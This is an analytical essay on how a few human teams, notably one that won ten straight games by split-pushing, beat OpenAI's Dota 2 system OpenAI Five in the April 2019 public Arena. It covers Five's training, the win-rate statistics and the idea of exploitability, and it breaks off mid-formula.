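# How public teams repeatedly beat OpenAI Five in the April 2019 Arena

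## OpenAI Five and the public test

OpenAI Five was a computer system that played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program starts by acting at random and gradually learns from rewards and penalties. On 13 April 2019, Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Five days later, OpenAI opened the OpenAI Five Arena, where the public could play against Five for one long weekend, to find out whether people could exploit it. Five won 99.4% of its competitive games in the Arena, but a few teams beat it more than once.

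### The game

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Each base has a main building called the Ancient, and a team loses when its Ancient falls. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Both sides send a steady stream of creeps down each lane. Creeps are small computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Towers guard the lanes, and a team has to destroy towers to get into the enemy base and reach the Ancient (The Register, 2018).

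Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns gold, which buys items that make a hero stronger. A hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening minutes may kill a whole group with a single stroke near the end. Players therefore keep choosing between collecting gold, fighting the other team and attacking buildings. Fights matter because a dead hero is out of play for a while and cannot defend anything, but a team can win most fights and still lose the game if its buildings fall elsewhere on the map.

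A team sees only the areas of that map around its own units and buildings, and has to guess what the opponents are doing elsewhere. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's technical paper on the project, puts a game at roughly 20,000 decisions for each of Five's heroes, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

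### How Five played and how it learned

OpenAI Five chose its actions using a policy, a rule that turns everything an agent has observed so far into a probability for each possible next action. The policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI ran five identical copies, one for each hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they see, so the copies received almost the same input, with an extra signal that identified the hero each one controlled. Most of the network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one step to the next, so each copy had its own running memory of the game.

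At each step, the network received about 16,000 numbers instead of the image on the screen. They came through a programming interface that Valve, the game's developer, provides for bots, and included positions, health, and the time until an ability is ready again. Berner and colleagues explain that they chose this input because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing the picture for every training game would have multiplied the computing bill. Like human players, Five could not see the hidden parts of the map. But it received at once everything its team could see, while a person has to move the camera and click to get the same information. On the other hand, the input left out some details that humans can find, and when the map was crowded it covered only the 30 creeps on each side closest to Five's heroes. Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, a little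 faster than the 250 or so that is typical for people. Hand-written rules handled a few tasks, such as buying items.

Five learned through self-play, meaning it played games against itself. OpenAI (2018) describes this process for an earlier, smaller version. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training they were collecting gold and contesting lanes, and after several days they had picked up basic human strategies. With more training, they learned the coordinated push, in which all five heroes attack together.

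Rewards guided this process. A win earned the team 5 points, but wins are rare in a game of 20,000 steps, so OpenAI added rewards for things players generally consider good, such as gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings. A hero lost a point for dying. The system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so one side's gain was always the other's loss.

In 80% of the training games Five played against its latest version, and in the other 20% against past versions. The past versions were there to prevent what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, in which a policy becomes very good at beating its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else. The system did not pick old opponents evenly. Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the system picked it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current version beat it, the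 score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions in the pool. When the old version won, its score stayed where it was. Versions that still caused trouble therefore came up more and more often, and versions that Five had outgrown faded away.

Training against earlier versions of Five is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it only finds those that an earlier version could exploit. OpenAI tried to widen the range of situations by randomly varying the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the items in training games. It also assigned heroes to particular lanes and penalised them for leaving, because at one stage all five agents had taken to walking down a single lane together and fighting anyone they met. A later small-scale experiment found little benefit from the lane assignments. All of these training games were still between versions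 of the same policy.

Almost none of Five's training experience came from people. Berner and colleagues mention one use of data from human games. When the system varied the items in training, it chose substitutes from those that people usually buy for that hero. Five learned no strategy from human play. By the match against OG, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, the speech that opened the event, OpenAI co-founder Brockman joked at OG's expense that for Five, the match would be like meeting an alien intelligence, a fair description given how little human data it had trained on.

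### A restricted version of Dota 2

OpenAI Five played a smaller version of Dota 2 than professionals do. The game had 117 heroes at the time, and Five supported 17 of them. OpenAI also removed the items that let a player temporarily control several units, because they would have added technical complexity. OpenAI (2019) reports that it tried to expand the hero pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and that the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match against OG.

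A small pool of heroes helped Five in the draft, when the teams take turns picking heroes before the game. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two teams. OpenAI computed Five's predicted chance of winning for each pairing, and a program then made the pick that left Five best off against the strongest reply. Computing every pairing would be impractical with 117 heroes.

In *OpenAI Finals*, a blog post published the day after the match, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) found the 17-hero limit disappointing because strategies learned under it may not carry over to the full game. Five had never learned to deal with the other hundred heroes, but its human opponents in the Arena could not use them either, so they found any weaknesses using only the 17.

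### Five against professionals

Five's early games against top professionals went badly. Berner and colleagues' match list shows that it lost two of three private games against Team Secret, a professional team, on 9 August 2018. Two weeks later, at The International, the game's world championship, it lost to paiN Gaming after 52 minutes and to a team of Chinese stars after 46. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, and that it lost the first to "various high-level strategic pushes". PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* says that both human teams took time out to trap the bots in situations they could not escape.

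OpenAI's main remedy was more training, with about eight times as much computation in total. Between October 2018 and February 2019, Five won all ten of its private games against three professional teams: Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance. Five then played OG, which had won the same International at which Five lost, according to Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players just yet* (2018). Five won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions in an esports game.

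OG was probably not the best team in the world by then, as a ranking Irpan looked up had it in eleventh place. He did not think this mattered much, and the private matches support him. OpenAI Five beat four professional teams in a row without losing a game, so it was very strong by ordinary standards.

### What the Arena was for

OpenAI announced the Arena at the end of the OG match. It ran from 6 pm Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019 until just before midnight on Sunday 21 April, about 78 hours. Anyone could register, and a public leaderboard recorded the results. Players could choose a competitive game, in which five humans played against Five, or a cooperative game, in which humans and copies of Five played on the same team. Only the competitive games bear on whether people could beat Five. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* compares the cooperative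 games to a show match at the OG event, where each side had two people and three bots. Five had never trained with human teammates, and OpenAI was surprised at how well the cooperation worked.

OpenAI stated the research question beforehand: "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". It had reason to ask because visitors to The International in 2017 had found tricks that beat its earlier one-on-one bot, days after that bot had defeated some of the best players in the world (OpenAI, *More on Dota 2*, 2017).

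The win over OG could not settle the question, because two games are a very small sample. If Five had had only an even chance in each game, it would still have won both a quarter of the time. Its private wins make odds that low implausible, but none of the three teams in those games played it more than four times, so they had little opportunity to work out how it behaved. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, thought this mattered most. In an interview after the match, which Irpan quotes, he said that OG would surely take at least one game out of five, and that over 50 games it would start to win "very very reliably". He believed that Five had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, the contest over which parts of the map each team can see. He made this forecast after losing, and it was not tested because OG did not get to play the 50 games.

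A larger sample against champions would still have measured something else. Write $w(\pi, \sigma)$ for the probability that a fixed policy $\pi$ beats an opponent who plays strategy $\sigma$, averaged over the two sides of the map. A long series against OG estimates $w$ for the way OG plays. Exploitability depends on the lowest value that any opponent can force:

$$\min_{\sigma} w(\pi, \sigma)$$

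For a perfect policy this minimum is one half, since an opponent could always copy the policy and break even. For a flawed policy it may be close to zero, even if the policy beats every professional team that plays in the normal way. A strategy that beats such a policy may lose to ordinary human teams and work only because it leads to situations that were rare in the policy's training, which researchers call out-of-distribution play. Champions have no particular reason to practise such a strategy. Berner and colleagues likewise argue that a showmatch demonstrates great skill, but not an understanding of everything the human community might try.

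Before the Arena opened, Irpan predicted that someone would find a gimmick that Five could not handle, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. He allowed that Five might simply be too good, as the Go program AlphaGo Master had been when it beat professionals 60 times in a row, although far more than 60 people would be playing Five. Repeated wins by one team would prove that Five had a weakness, but a weekend without them would show only that nobody had found one in 78 hours.

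OpenAI also froze the model, so its parameters no longer changed. In a Reddit question session that weekend, OpenAI team member nadipity relayed an answer from a colleague, David Farhi, that the team had exported a copy from the training system a few days earlier and that this copy learned nothing from the Arena. Training continued elsewhere, but the team did not expect to swap in a newer version because the gain would be too small to justify the technical risk. Five sampled its actions from probabilities, so no two games were exactly alike, but its tendencies were the same on Sunday night as on Thursday evening, and its memory covered only the game in progress. A team that lost could look at what had happened, change its plan and play again. nadipity listed this among the human side's advantages, along with knowing that they were playing an AI.

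Training Five on the Arena games would hardly have changed this. Farhi expected them to get lost among the millions of games Five played against itself, and noted that the Arena had so far produced less play than Five went through in about a minute of training.

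## What the 99.4% counts

OpenAI tweeted the Arena's results the day after it closed and published fuller figures in its technical paper that December. In that paper, Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against Five. Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42.

The 99.4% win rate excludes the cooperative games, which made up about five out of six games played. OpenAI's tweet, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), lists these 35,466 games separately. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combined the two kinds, giving a total of 42,729 matches followed by the 99.4% rate. Some later accounts therefore wrongly report that Five won 99.4% of about 42,700 games.

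The published totals also differ slightly. The tweet's two figures add up to 42,723 games, six fewer than GamesBeat reports. ONE Esports gives 34,466 cooperative games, which is probably a typo because it would make the total a thousand too low.

### Games, teams and players

The 99.4% is a share of games, but many accounts reported it as a share of people. GamesBeat did so in its headline, and Engadget wrote that Five beat "99.4 percent of all challengers". Berner and colleagues made the same mistake in one sentence of their paper, although they give the correct figures a few paragraphs later. WIN.gg reported the 42 games Five lost as 42 winning teams.

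Of the 3,193 teams, 29 (0.9%) won at least once, so 99.1% never won. For individual players, GamesBeat reports 115 winners and WIN.gg reports 15,019 people in competitive mode, so 0.8% of players won. The headline of Clayton's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot* is therefore true, though the article gives only the rate for games.

The percentages are close because few teams won, and most of those that did won only once. If each of the 29 winning teams had won ten games, Five would have lost 290 games, but the share of teams that never won would still be 99.1%.

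A win rate over games is also a poor guide to exploitability. If team $j$ played $n_j$ games using strategy $\sigma_j$, the Arena's win rate estimates an average of Five's chances $w(\pi, \sigma_j)$, weighted by the number of games:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_j n_j \, w(\pi, \sigma_j)}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Exploitability depends on the lowest $w$, which has little effect on this average. A team that found a perfect strategy and won ten games with it would have lowered Five's win rate by 0.14 percentage points.

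OpenAI gave two totals for the people who played in either mode. Its tweet gives 30,937, while Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players from 225 countries, a total GamesBeat also reports. WIN.gg reports 18,689 cooperative players, and adding the 15,019 competitive players gives 33,708. The smaller total fits if about 2,800 people played both modes, but the larger total exceeds the two groups combined.

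The playing time, however, fits a total of 39,356 players better than 30,937. OpenAI put it at 10.7 years, but 42,723 games of 45 minutes would last only 3.7 years, so the figure must be the sum of each player's time. That is 2.4 hours each for 39,356 people, close to the average of two and a half hours that GamesBeat reports, or three hours each for 30,937. The win rate does not depend on which total is right.

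### Abandoned games

In 3,140 of the 7,215 games that Five won, people left before the end. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often quit when they were losing, while Five never quits. Some teams left right after the draft because they did not like their heroes. The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* treats every abandoned game as an admission of defeat, but Berner and colleagues say people probably left a small number for technical or personal reasons.

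Without the abandoned games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, and the human win rate rises from 0.58% to 1.02%. GamesBeat mixed up the two calculations by reporting 4,075 wins with a 99.4% win rate.

The 99.4% is a little too high because it counts games that teams quit right after the draft, before either side had lost. The 99.0% is a little too low. It leaves out many games that Five was winning but none that it was losing, since Five never quit. It also favours the human teams, which could quit after a bad draft, start again, and finish only the games in which they liked their heroes.

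If people had finished all 3,140 abandoned games and won them as often as the games they did finish, they would have had about 32 more wins. They would probably have had fewer, because they were behind in many of those games. Five's win rate was therefore most likely between 99.0% and 99.4%. The choice between the two rates matters little for whether anyone could beat Five reliably, because both include the same 42 losses.

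### How the weekend went

The first human win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the Arena, according to GamesBeat. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to Five's 24. ONE Esports also mentions allegations of cheating "from the human players' side" but gives no details, and it is unclear from the wording whether the human players made the allegations or were accused.

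WIN.gg reports that only three teams had beaten Five after 1,000 games. If each had won once, the teams' win rate was 0.3%, about half the final 0.58%. There were too few wins to show that people were learning to beat the frozen model. At the final rate, one would expect about six wins in 1,000 games, and three or fewer would happen by chance about one time in six. The rate also did not rise steadily to the end. On 21 April, the last day, Brockman put Five's losses at 0.7%, slightly above the final rate, in a tweet that Packt Hub (2019) quotes.

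Player.One (2019) breaks down the 42 human wins by side of the map. People won 27 games as Radiant, the side whose base is in the bottom-left corner, and 15 as Dire, the side in the opposite corner. The gap probably reflects a small advantage for Radiant and chance more than any weakness in Five. In the Reddit session that nadipity started, another OpenAI team member put Radiant's win rate at 55–56% when two copies of Five played each other with random heroes. At that rate, Radiant would have about 23 of the 42 wins if people had played both sides equally often, and 27 is within the range of chance.

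The winners were very good players. GamesBeat gives their average solo matchmaking rating, the number Dota 2 uses to match people of similar skill, as 6,500, and 63% of the winners were in Immortal, the game's highest tier. OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. These ratings are some evidence against Irpan's prediction that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published how often highly rated teams lost. When someone in nadipity's session asked for win rates by rating, the team replied that it had only public data, so the average of 6,500 may leave out winners who kept their ratings private.

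Teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. If that figure is their total wins divided by their total games, the 29 teams played about 175 games, or about six each. The teams that never won played an average of 2.2 games each. Playing more games may have helped teams win, but a team that has just won also has more reason to keep playing.

The 24% includes only teams that won at least one game, so it doesn't measure a good team's chance of beating Five. The calculation leaves out an equally good team that lost all its games, and it counts a team that played twice and got lucky once at 50%.

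### The repeat winners

Teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so if the 42 human wins had been spread randomly across games, nearly all of them would have gone to different teams. Only 29 teams won a game, so some teams were much more likely to win than others.

Published accounts agree that one team won ten games in a row. Player.One names its leader as "ainodehna", and ONE Esports reports that the team avoided fights and went for buildings. The accounts differ on the shorter streaks. GamesBeat writes that four teams won two games in a row and "a measly 3 teams won 3 (one team won 10)", which can be read in several ways. Engadget reports that one team won ten in a row and three others won three. WIN.gg reports that two teams had streaks of between three and ten.

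The 29 winning teams each won at least once, which accounts for 29 of the 42 wins and leaves 13. Nine of those went to the ten-win team, so all the other repeat winners together had at most four wins beyond their first. To check each reading against these totals, the table shows the fewest wins that 29 winning teams could have had under it.

| Reading of the streaks | Fewest wins |
|---|---|
| GamesBeat, all groups separate: four teams with two, three with three, one with ten | 48 |
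| GamesBeat, ten-win team among the three: four with two, two with three, one with ten | 46 |
| Engadget: three with three, one with ten | 44 |
| GamesBeat, four teams with at least two, three of which had at least three: one with two, two with three, one with ten | 43 |
| WIN.gg for the long streaks, GamesBeat for four teams with at least two: two with two, one with three, one with ten | 42 |

No reading of GamesBeat or Engadget fits on its own. WIN.gg's account could be right, but it covers only the two longest streaks. Combined with GamesBeat's four teams, it gives exactly 42 wins. This is the most plausible reconstruction, but it is still a guess because it assumes that no team won a game outside its longest streak.

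It also assumes that there were 29 winning teams, but The Verge and Player.One both report 22. With 22 teams, even the first row of the table would need only 41 wins, and the streaks would no longer be conclusive. The count of 115 winning players is possible with either figure. Twenty-two teams of five have only 110 places, so at least one team would have had to change its line-up. With 29 teams there are 145 places, so some people would have had to win with more than one team. Both figures could be right if a changed line-up counts as a new team in only one of them. The better figure is 29, because OpenAI held the game records and published that number after months of analysis.

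If the figure of 29 is right and the ten-win team won no other games, between one and four other teams beat Five more than once. The evidence that anyone could beat Five reliably therefore comes mainly from one team.

### Ten wins in a row

Ten wins are a small sample, but they are enough to rule out luck. If a team has the same chance $p$ of winning each game, and the games are independent, its chance of winning ten in a row is $p^{10}$. At the overall human rate this is

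$$0.0058^{10} \approx 4 \times 10^{-23}$$

The streak could have started at any of the 7,257 games, but multiplying by 7,257 still gives only about $3 \times 10^{-19}$. The overall rate is a low bar, however, since most of the teams behind it were much weaker than the winners. At the 24% rate of teams that won at least once, the chance is

$$0.24^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 1.6 million. Those teams played about 175 games, so the chance of a streak like this starting somewhere among them was at most about one in 9,000. And 24% is generous, because it already includes the ten wins.

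The same calculation can run in reverse to give a lower bound on the team's true win rate. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which ten straight wins would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

If this team had been chosen in advance, its ten wins out of ten would thus be good evidence that it beat Five at least 74% of the time. But it stands out because it had the longest streak of 3,193 teams, and a team selected that way has usually been lucky, so its record usually overstates its skill.

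A simple, cautious correction divides the 5% by the number of chances for such a streak. Dividing by the 29 winning teams lowers the bound to 53%. That correction is still too small, because those teams were also singled out only because they won. Dividing by all 7,257 games, any of which could have been the first of the ten, lowers the bound to 30%. The team's true win rate may well have been much higher, but 30% is already about fifty times the overall human rate.

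The bound applies only to how the team played during the streak. If the team lost several games while working out its strategy, its record for the whole weekend was worse, but the finished strategy would be no less effective. It would be a more serious problem if the leaderboard ignored abandoned games when counting streaks. The team could then have quit whenever the draft went badly, and its ten wins would show how often it won with heroes it liked, not how often it could beat Five from the start of the draft.

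## How the winning teams beat it

The team that won ten games in a row used the same plan in every game, which was to avoid Five's heroes and destroy its buildings. The only detailed account of this plan is a short news report by ONE Esports, which neither names the team nor quotes its players. *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019), a set of slides for a talk at Heidelberg University, also reports that ten of Five's losses were to one team, but doesn't describe how that team played. OpenAI's developers said during the Arena that they planned to release replay files, but no known replay or player's account confirms the tactics or connects them to the name "ainodehna".

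Parts of the account have independent support. In the question session that nadipity started, players listed split-pushing and invisibility among Five's weaknesses while the Arena was still running. But not every team won by avoiding fights. Alpha Red, the first team to beat Five, killed more heroes than it lost.

### The ten-win strategy

The main tactic was split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in separate lanes while avoiding the other team's heroes. This denied Five the team fights it was best at. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn From OpenAI* (2019), an analysis on a Dota 2 statistics site, attributes most of Five's success to split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack together, when to use a spell and how long a hero could survive.

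Winning a fight against Five also gained a human team less than usual. A dead hero can pay gold to return immediately, which players call a buyback, and Dotabuff observed that from about level nine most of Five's heroes bought back as soon as they died. Five spread its gold evenly across the team, so even its most important heroes could afford to buy back. A team that won a fight could therefore face the same heroes again before it had destroyed anything.

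Split-pushing is risky because Five's heroes can attack the base together and win first while the human players are spread across the map. The team guarded against this by cutting creeps, which means going behind the front line to kill a wave of Five's creeps before it reaches the human team's buildings. Backdoor protection makes buildings much harder to destroy when no attacking creeps are nearby, so Five's heroes could still reach the base but needed far longer to destroy it.

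Under the game's rules, creep cutting should also have helped the human team attack. The player who killed Five's creeps earned gold. With nothing in the lane to stop them, the human team's creeps could then keep walking towards Five's buildings, where their arrival removed backdoor protection.

A player alone behind enemy lines is an easy target for a gank, a surprise attack by several heroes on one. The team used invisibility to escape these attacks and to hit a building and leave before Five could respond. Each escape denied Five the gold for a kill and the time it would have had while the hero was dead.

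The last step was to destroy the Ancient. According to ONE Esports, Five was slow to defend it, and the human players had bought items designed for damaging buildings, so they could destroy it quickly once they had cleared the way. Such items are a poor choice for a team that expects to fight, but the strategy had turned the game into a race to destroy buildings, and the items gave Five less time to return.

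Brockman told GamesBeat that players had catalogued Five's weaknesses but found none of the easy exploits that work against hand-written bots. The ten-win strategy fits that description. The team could repeat it, but it required five people to coordinate several difficult tactics.

### OG had tried parts of it

Two of these tactics had already failed against Five. In the first game of the April match, OG's Topson played Riki, a hero who can become invisible, and his teammate Ceb used Viper to cut creeps. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes the line-up as an attempt to exploit Five's perceived weaknesses. It worked for a while, and about five minutes in, OG killed three of Five's heroes in close succession. But once Five started looking for team fights, it kept winning them. Berner and colleagues report that at about 18 minutes Five killed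 three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and estimated its chance of winning at 95%.

The comparison suggests that invisibility and creep cutting were not enough unless a team also avoided fights. The evidence is weak because OG played this way for only one game and had not tested the tactics beforehand, while Arena teams could try again as often as they liked.

### What Five met in training

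Five was most likely weak against this style because its training opponents seldom played this way. It trained only against current and past versions of itself, which tended to group up and fight. Berner and colleagues write that early in training, Five prioritized large fights over collecting resources. It won quickly if it got ahead, but it had no way to recover if the other team avoided fights early, and it often lost those games after more than 45 minutes.

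Later versions of Five were more flexible. They still relied heavily on group battles, but when behind they avoided fights and collected gold. They also moved heroes around the map more often than people do. When a player in nadipity's session asked whether Five could do anything except push with all five heroes, OpenAI's FakePsyho replied that its strategies were much more varied. Five's copies therefore did sometimes avoid fights in training, but a team that does this to collect gold poses a different problem from one that does it to destroy buildings.

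In a Reddit thread on the OG match, gwern asked whether more training had fixed Five's long-term strategy or only made its early game so strong that nobody could test the rest. OG never got far enough ahead to show which. The ten-win streak suggests that at least part of the old weakness remained.

Self-play gives a policy little reason to fix a weakness that its opponents do not exploit. Leaving aside the extra rewards for things like gold, training raises the policy's average chance of winning against the opponents it meets. If $\mu(\sigma)$ is the share of training games in which the opponent plays strategy $\sigma$, that average is

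$$\sum_{\sigma} \mu(\sigma)\, w(\pi, \sigma)$$

If a strategy appeared in one training game in 10,000, going from always losing to it to always beating it would raise OpenAI Five's average win rate in training by only 0.01 percentage points, but a human team can use that strategy in every game.

If split-pushing beats Five, a copy that tried it in training should have won, so it is unclear why training didn't reinforce it. One possible explanation is that split-pushing only works when several heroes do it together for minutes at a time. A single hero who wanders off leaves four teammates to fight five, so the first small steps towards the strategy probably lose games. A player in nadipity's session asked how a system that learns through small changes could jump from one strategy to the other. OpenAI's suchenzang answered that nobody could say how far apart the two strategies were inside the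 network, so the change might not be a jump at all.

Five did learn to move heroes between lanes early in the game, even though this means giving up some reward at first. FakePsyho said this had turned out easier to learn than the team expected. The need for a short-term sacrifice is therefore at best part of the explanation.

Nor do the rewards explain why Five was slow to defend its Ancient. Berner and colleagues assigned up to 5 points to changes in an Ancient's health, the same as for winning the game. The extra rewards shrank as a game went on, by a factor of

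$$0.6^{T/10}$$

after $T$ minutes, which is about 0.1 at 45 minutes. But the reward for winning did not shrink, and a team that loses its Ancient loses the game. Five also received the health of its own buildings at every step, so it had the information it needed. More probably, the Ancient had rarely come under attack in training while Five's heroes were alive and far away.

### The 2017 exploits and the attempt to prevent more

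OpenAI had seen this kind of weakness before, when visitors to The International in 2017 beat its one-on-one bot. They played more than 1,000 games against it, and OpenAI found three types of successful exploit.

The first exploit was creep pulling. A player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, and ended up leading dozens of them around the map. With its creeps gone from the lane, the bot eventually lost its tower. In the second exploit, players bought two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill and, if they used the head start well, a second. The third exploit took more skill, and several highly rated players used it to kill the bot at level one by hitting it with three to five of their hero's "raze" spells in a short time.

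Creep pulling closely resembles the creep cutting in the Arena. In both, a player removes the enemy's creeps behind the front line, and buildings decide the game while the bot's fighting skill matters less. People found these tricks long before they could beat the bot with normal play. Kollortz dates the first such win by a professional to 7 September, almost a month after the bot's public debut.

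The professional player Pajkatt had found a weakness earlier that week by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand, and Pajkatt baited it into a fight it lost. OpenAI added this choice of items to the bot's training. OpenAI expected similar fixes to work for the other exploits, but wrote that the five-player game would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

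OpenAI tried to create such situations for Five by randomising its training games. Berner and colleagues say this was meant to help Five discover skills that require a long series of actions, keep it from settling into one mediocre style, and prepare it for the variety of human strategies. Besides the line-ups and items, OpenAI varied heroes' starting gold, armour and movement speed, and the order in which they improved their abilities. It also varied the starting health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, from zero to full, because Five had learned to avoid him while he was too strong and had never tried again.

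OpenAI had some reason to expect randomised training to work. When a test player kept beating the one-on-one bot, OpenAI increased the randomisation in its training, and the player began to lose. Randomising speeds and items also directly addressed two of the gaps from 2017, since Five would have met unusually fast opponents and unexpected purchases many times in training.

But these changes mostly varied the conditions of a game rather than how the opponents played. Five still faced copies of itself, even when they had extra speed or a strange item. The lane assignments came closest to changing how it played, since they penalized a hero 0.15 points for each second in the wrong lane. That pushed the copies to spread out, but it did not teach them to avoid fights, cut creeps and go for the Ancient. suchenzang agreed in nadipity's session that special training scenarios could teach skills such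 as dealing with invisibility, and gave Roshan's health as an example.

Teams could exploit the same weakness repeatedly because the model was frozen, whereas OpenAI had retrained its 2017 bot between matches. WIN.gg reports that teams in the Arena repeated whatever had been most successful. Freezing the model prevented Five from correcting the weakness but did not create it.

### Scripted components

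Some of Five's limits would have remained however long it trained, because the final version still had four scripted components. These set the order in which each hero improved its abilities, bought items, decided which items a hero kept ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Berner and colleagues explain that most of these scripts were left over from the start of the project. Replacing them took engineering work and could destabilise training, and Five was already playing at a superhuman level.

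In the Arena, each of Five's heroes normally bought the same items in the same order, so Five could not respond to a split-pushing team by buying items better suited to stopping it. FakePsyho said that experiments with learned purchases had been promising, but the team ran out of time before the OG match.

The script also limited what Five could learn about its opponents. Its training copies could not decide to buy items for damaging buildings and then plan a game around them. When the system varied a copy's purchases, the changes did not depend on how the copy was playing. The ten-win team's combination of the right items and a matching plan was therefore probably even rarer in training than either part alone. This is an inference, but it would help explain why self-play did not find the strategy.

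Five's use of wards shows how a script could damage the rest of its play. A ward is an item that a player places on the map to see the area around it. Players noticed that Five sometimes put four in the same spot. A script bought the wards, and suchenzang's theory was that the heroes dropped them to make room for more valuable items. A hero can also make room by moving an item to its backpack, but another script controlled that. OpenAI had trained Five to manage the backpack itself, and it did about as well as the script, but the team removed the feature before the OG match because training had become unstable.

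After losing to Five, N0tail had suspected that it had a weakness in vision, and FakePsyho's comments support him. FakePsyho said that Five's warding was much worse than expected and had probably been better the previous summer. Poor vision would make it harder for Five to notice a lone hero approaching a building, but nobody has shown that this weakness decided any of the ten games.

In the tweet that ONE Esports quotes, Brockman called scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training", though he described them as just a handicap. But he described invisibility as something Five could still learn. OpenAI had excluded invisibility from Five's early test games in June 2018, so Five may have had less practice with it than with the rest of the game.

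The two categories may overlap. Players reveal invisible heroes mainly with items they buy, many of which are consumables. The script bought Five's consumables by a simple rule and stopped buying them after a certain point in the game. Five could learn to use these items better, but not to buy more of them when it faced an invisible opponent.

### Missing observations

Some information never reached the network. RogueCarpet, a player in nadipity's session, explained that Five could not see where Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, had been cast, so its heroes walked in, took damage and walked out again. RogueCarpet said Five had a similar problem with Fissure, which creates a wall, and detected the wall only when a hero could not move as expected. suchenzang agreed that the team had forgotten to include some observations. nadipity added that the team had once taken a long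 time to realise that Five was ignoring a homing missile because they had never let it see and attack the missile.

The technical paper complicates this explanation because its list of observations includes area-of-effect spells near each hero, and OpenAI improved this part of the input in January 2019. The input may have left out these two spells or shown them too coarsely, or Five may not have learned to use it well. Berner and colleagues say only that Five had trouble with the geometry of Fissure and rated Earthshaker, the hero who casts it, lower than people do.

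Either way, missing observations explain little about the ten-win streak. ONE Esports mentions neither spell. Five's input also included the number of visible creeps in each part of the map, so it had warning of an attack in a lane even when its heroes were elsewhere.

### The missing heroes

The restricted hero pool affected both sides. A few days before the Arena, the commenter aquamarlin391 argued in gwern's thread that split-pushing was the usual answer to Five's early group attacks, but that the 17 available heroes did not include the ones it needs. Split-pushing normally relies on very mobile heroes, who can slip past the enemy and attack undefended buildings.

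The ten-win team succeeded with the heroes it had, so this claim was too strong. The hero pool OpenAI announced in 2018 included Riki, as well as Queen of Pain, who can teleport short distances, and Death Prophet, whose most powerful spell damages buildings. But it lacked specialists such as Nature's Prophet, who can teleport anywhere on the map. The ban on items that control extra units also mattered, because people often use such units to attack a second lane without sending a hero there.

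OpenAI also chose the hero pool selectively. nadipity said the team at OpenAI began with the heroes it thought would be easiest for Five to learn, mostly those with simple abilities who attack from a distance, and later added others to balance the selection. Even in a small experiment with about 80 heroes, OpenAI left out those who rely on summoned units or illusions.

With the full hero pool, people would have had better heroes for split-pushing, so they could probably have beaten this version of Five more easily than they did in the Arena. It is less clear how a version trained on every hero would have done. Its copies would have had the same heroes in self-play, and if they had learned to split-push with them, it would have had to learn to defend against that.

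## What the episode shows about superhuman policies

A policy can be superhuman on average and still lose reliably to one strategy. The Arena results suggest that Five was such a policy. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in other systems, most clearly in programs that play Go.

### Exploitability and average strength

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability for games with two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Dota 2 fits if each team counts as one player. Let $v_i(\pi_i, \sigma)$ be player $i$'s expected result when playing policy $\pi_i$ against strategy $\sigma$, and let $v_i^*$ be the result that perfect play guarantees. The best response $b(\pi_i)$ is the opposing strategy that makes player $i$'s result as low as possible. A policy's shortfall is the gap between the two results:

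$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

Exploitability is the average shortfall of the two players, $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two guaranteed results add up to 1. For a policy that plays both sides of the map, the formula then becomes

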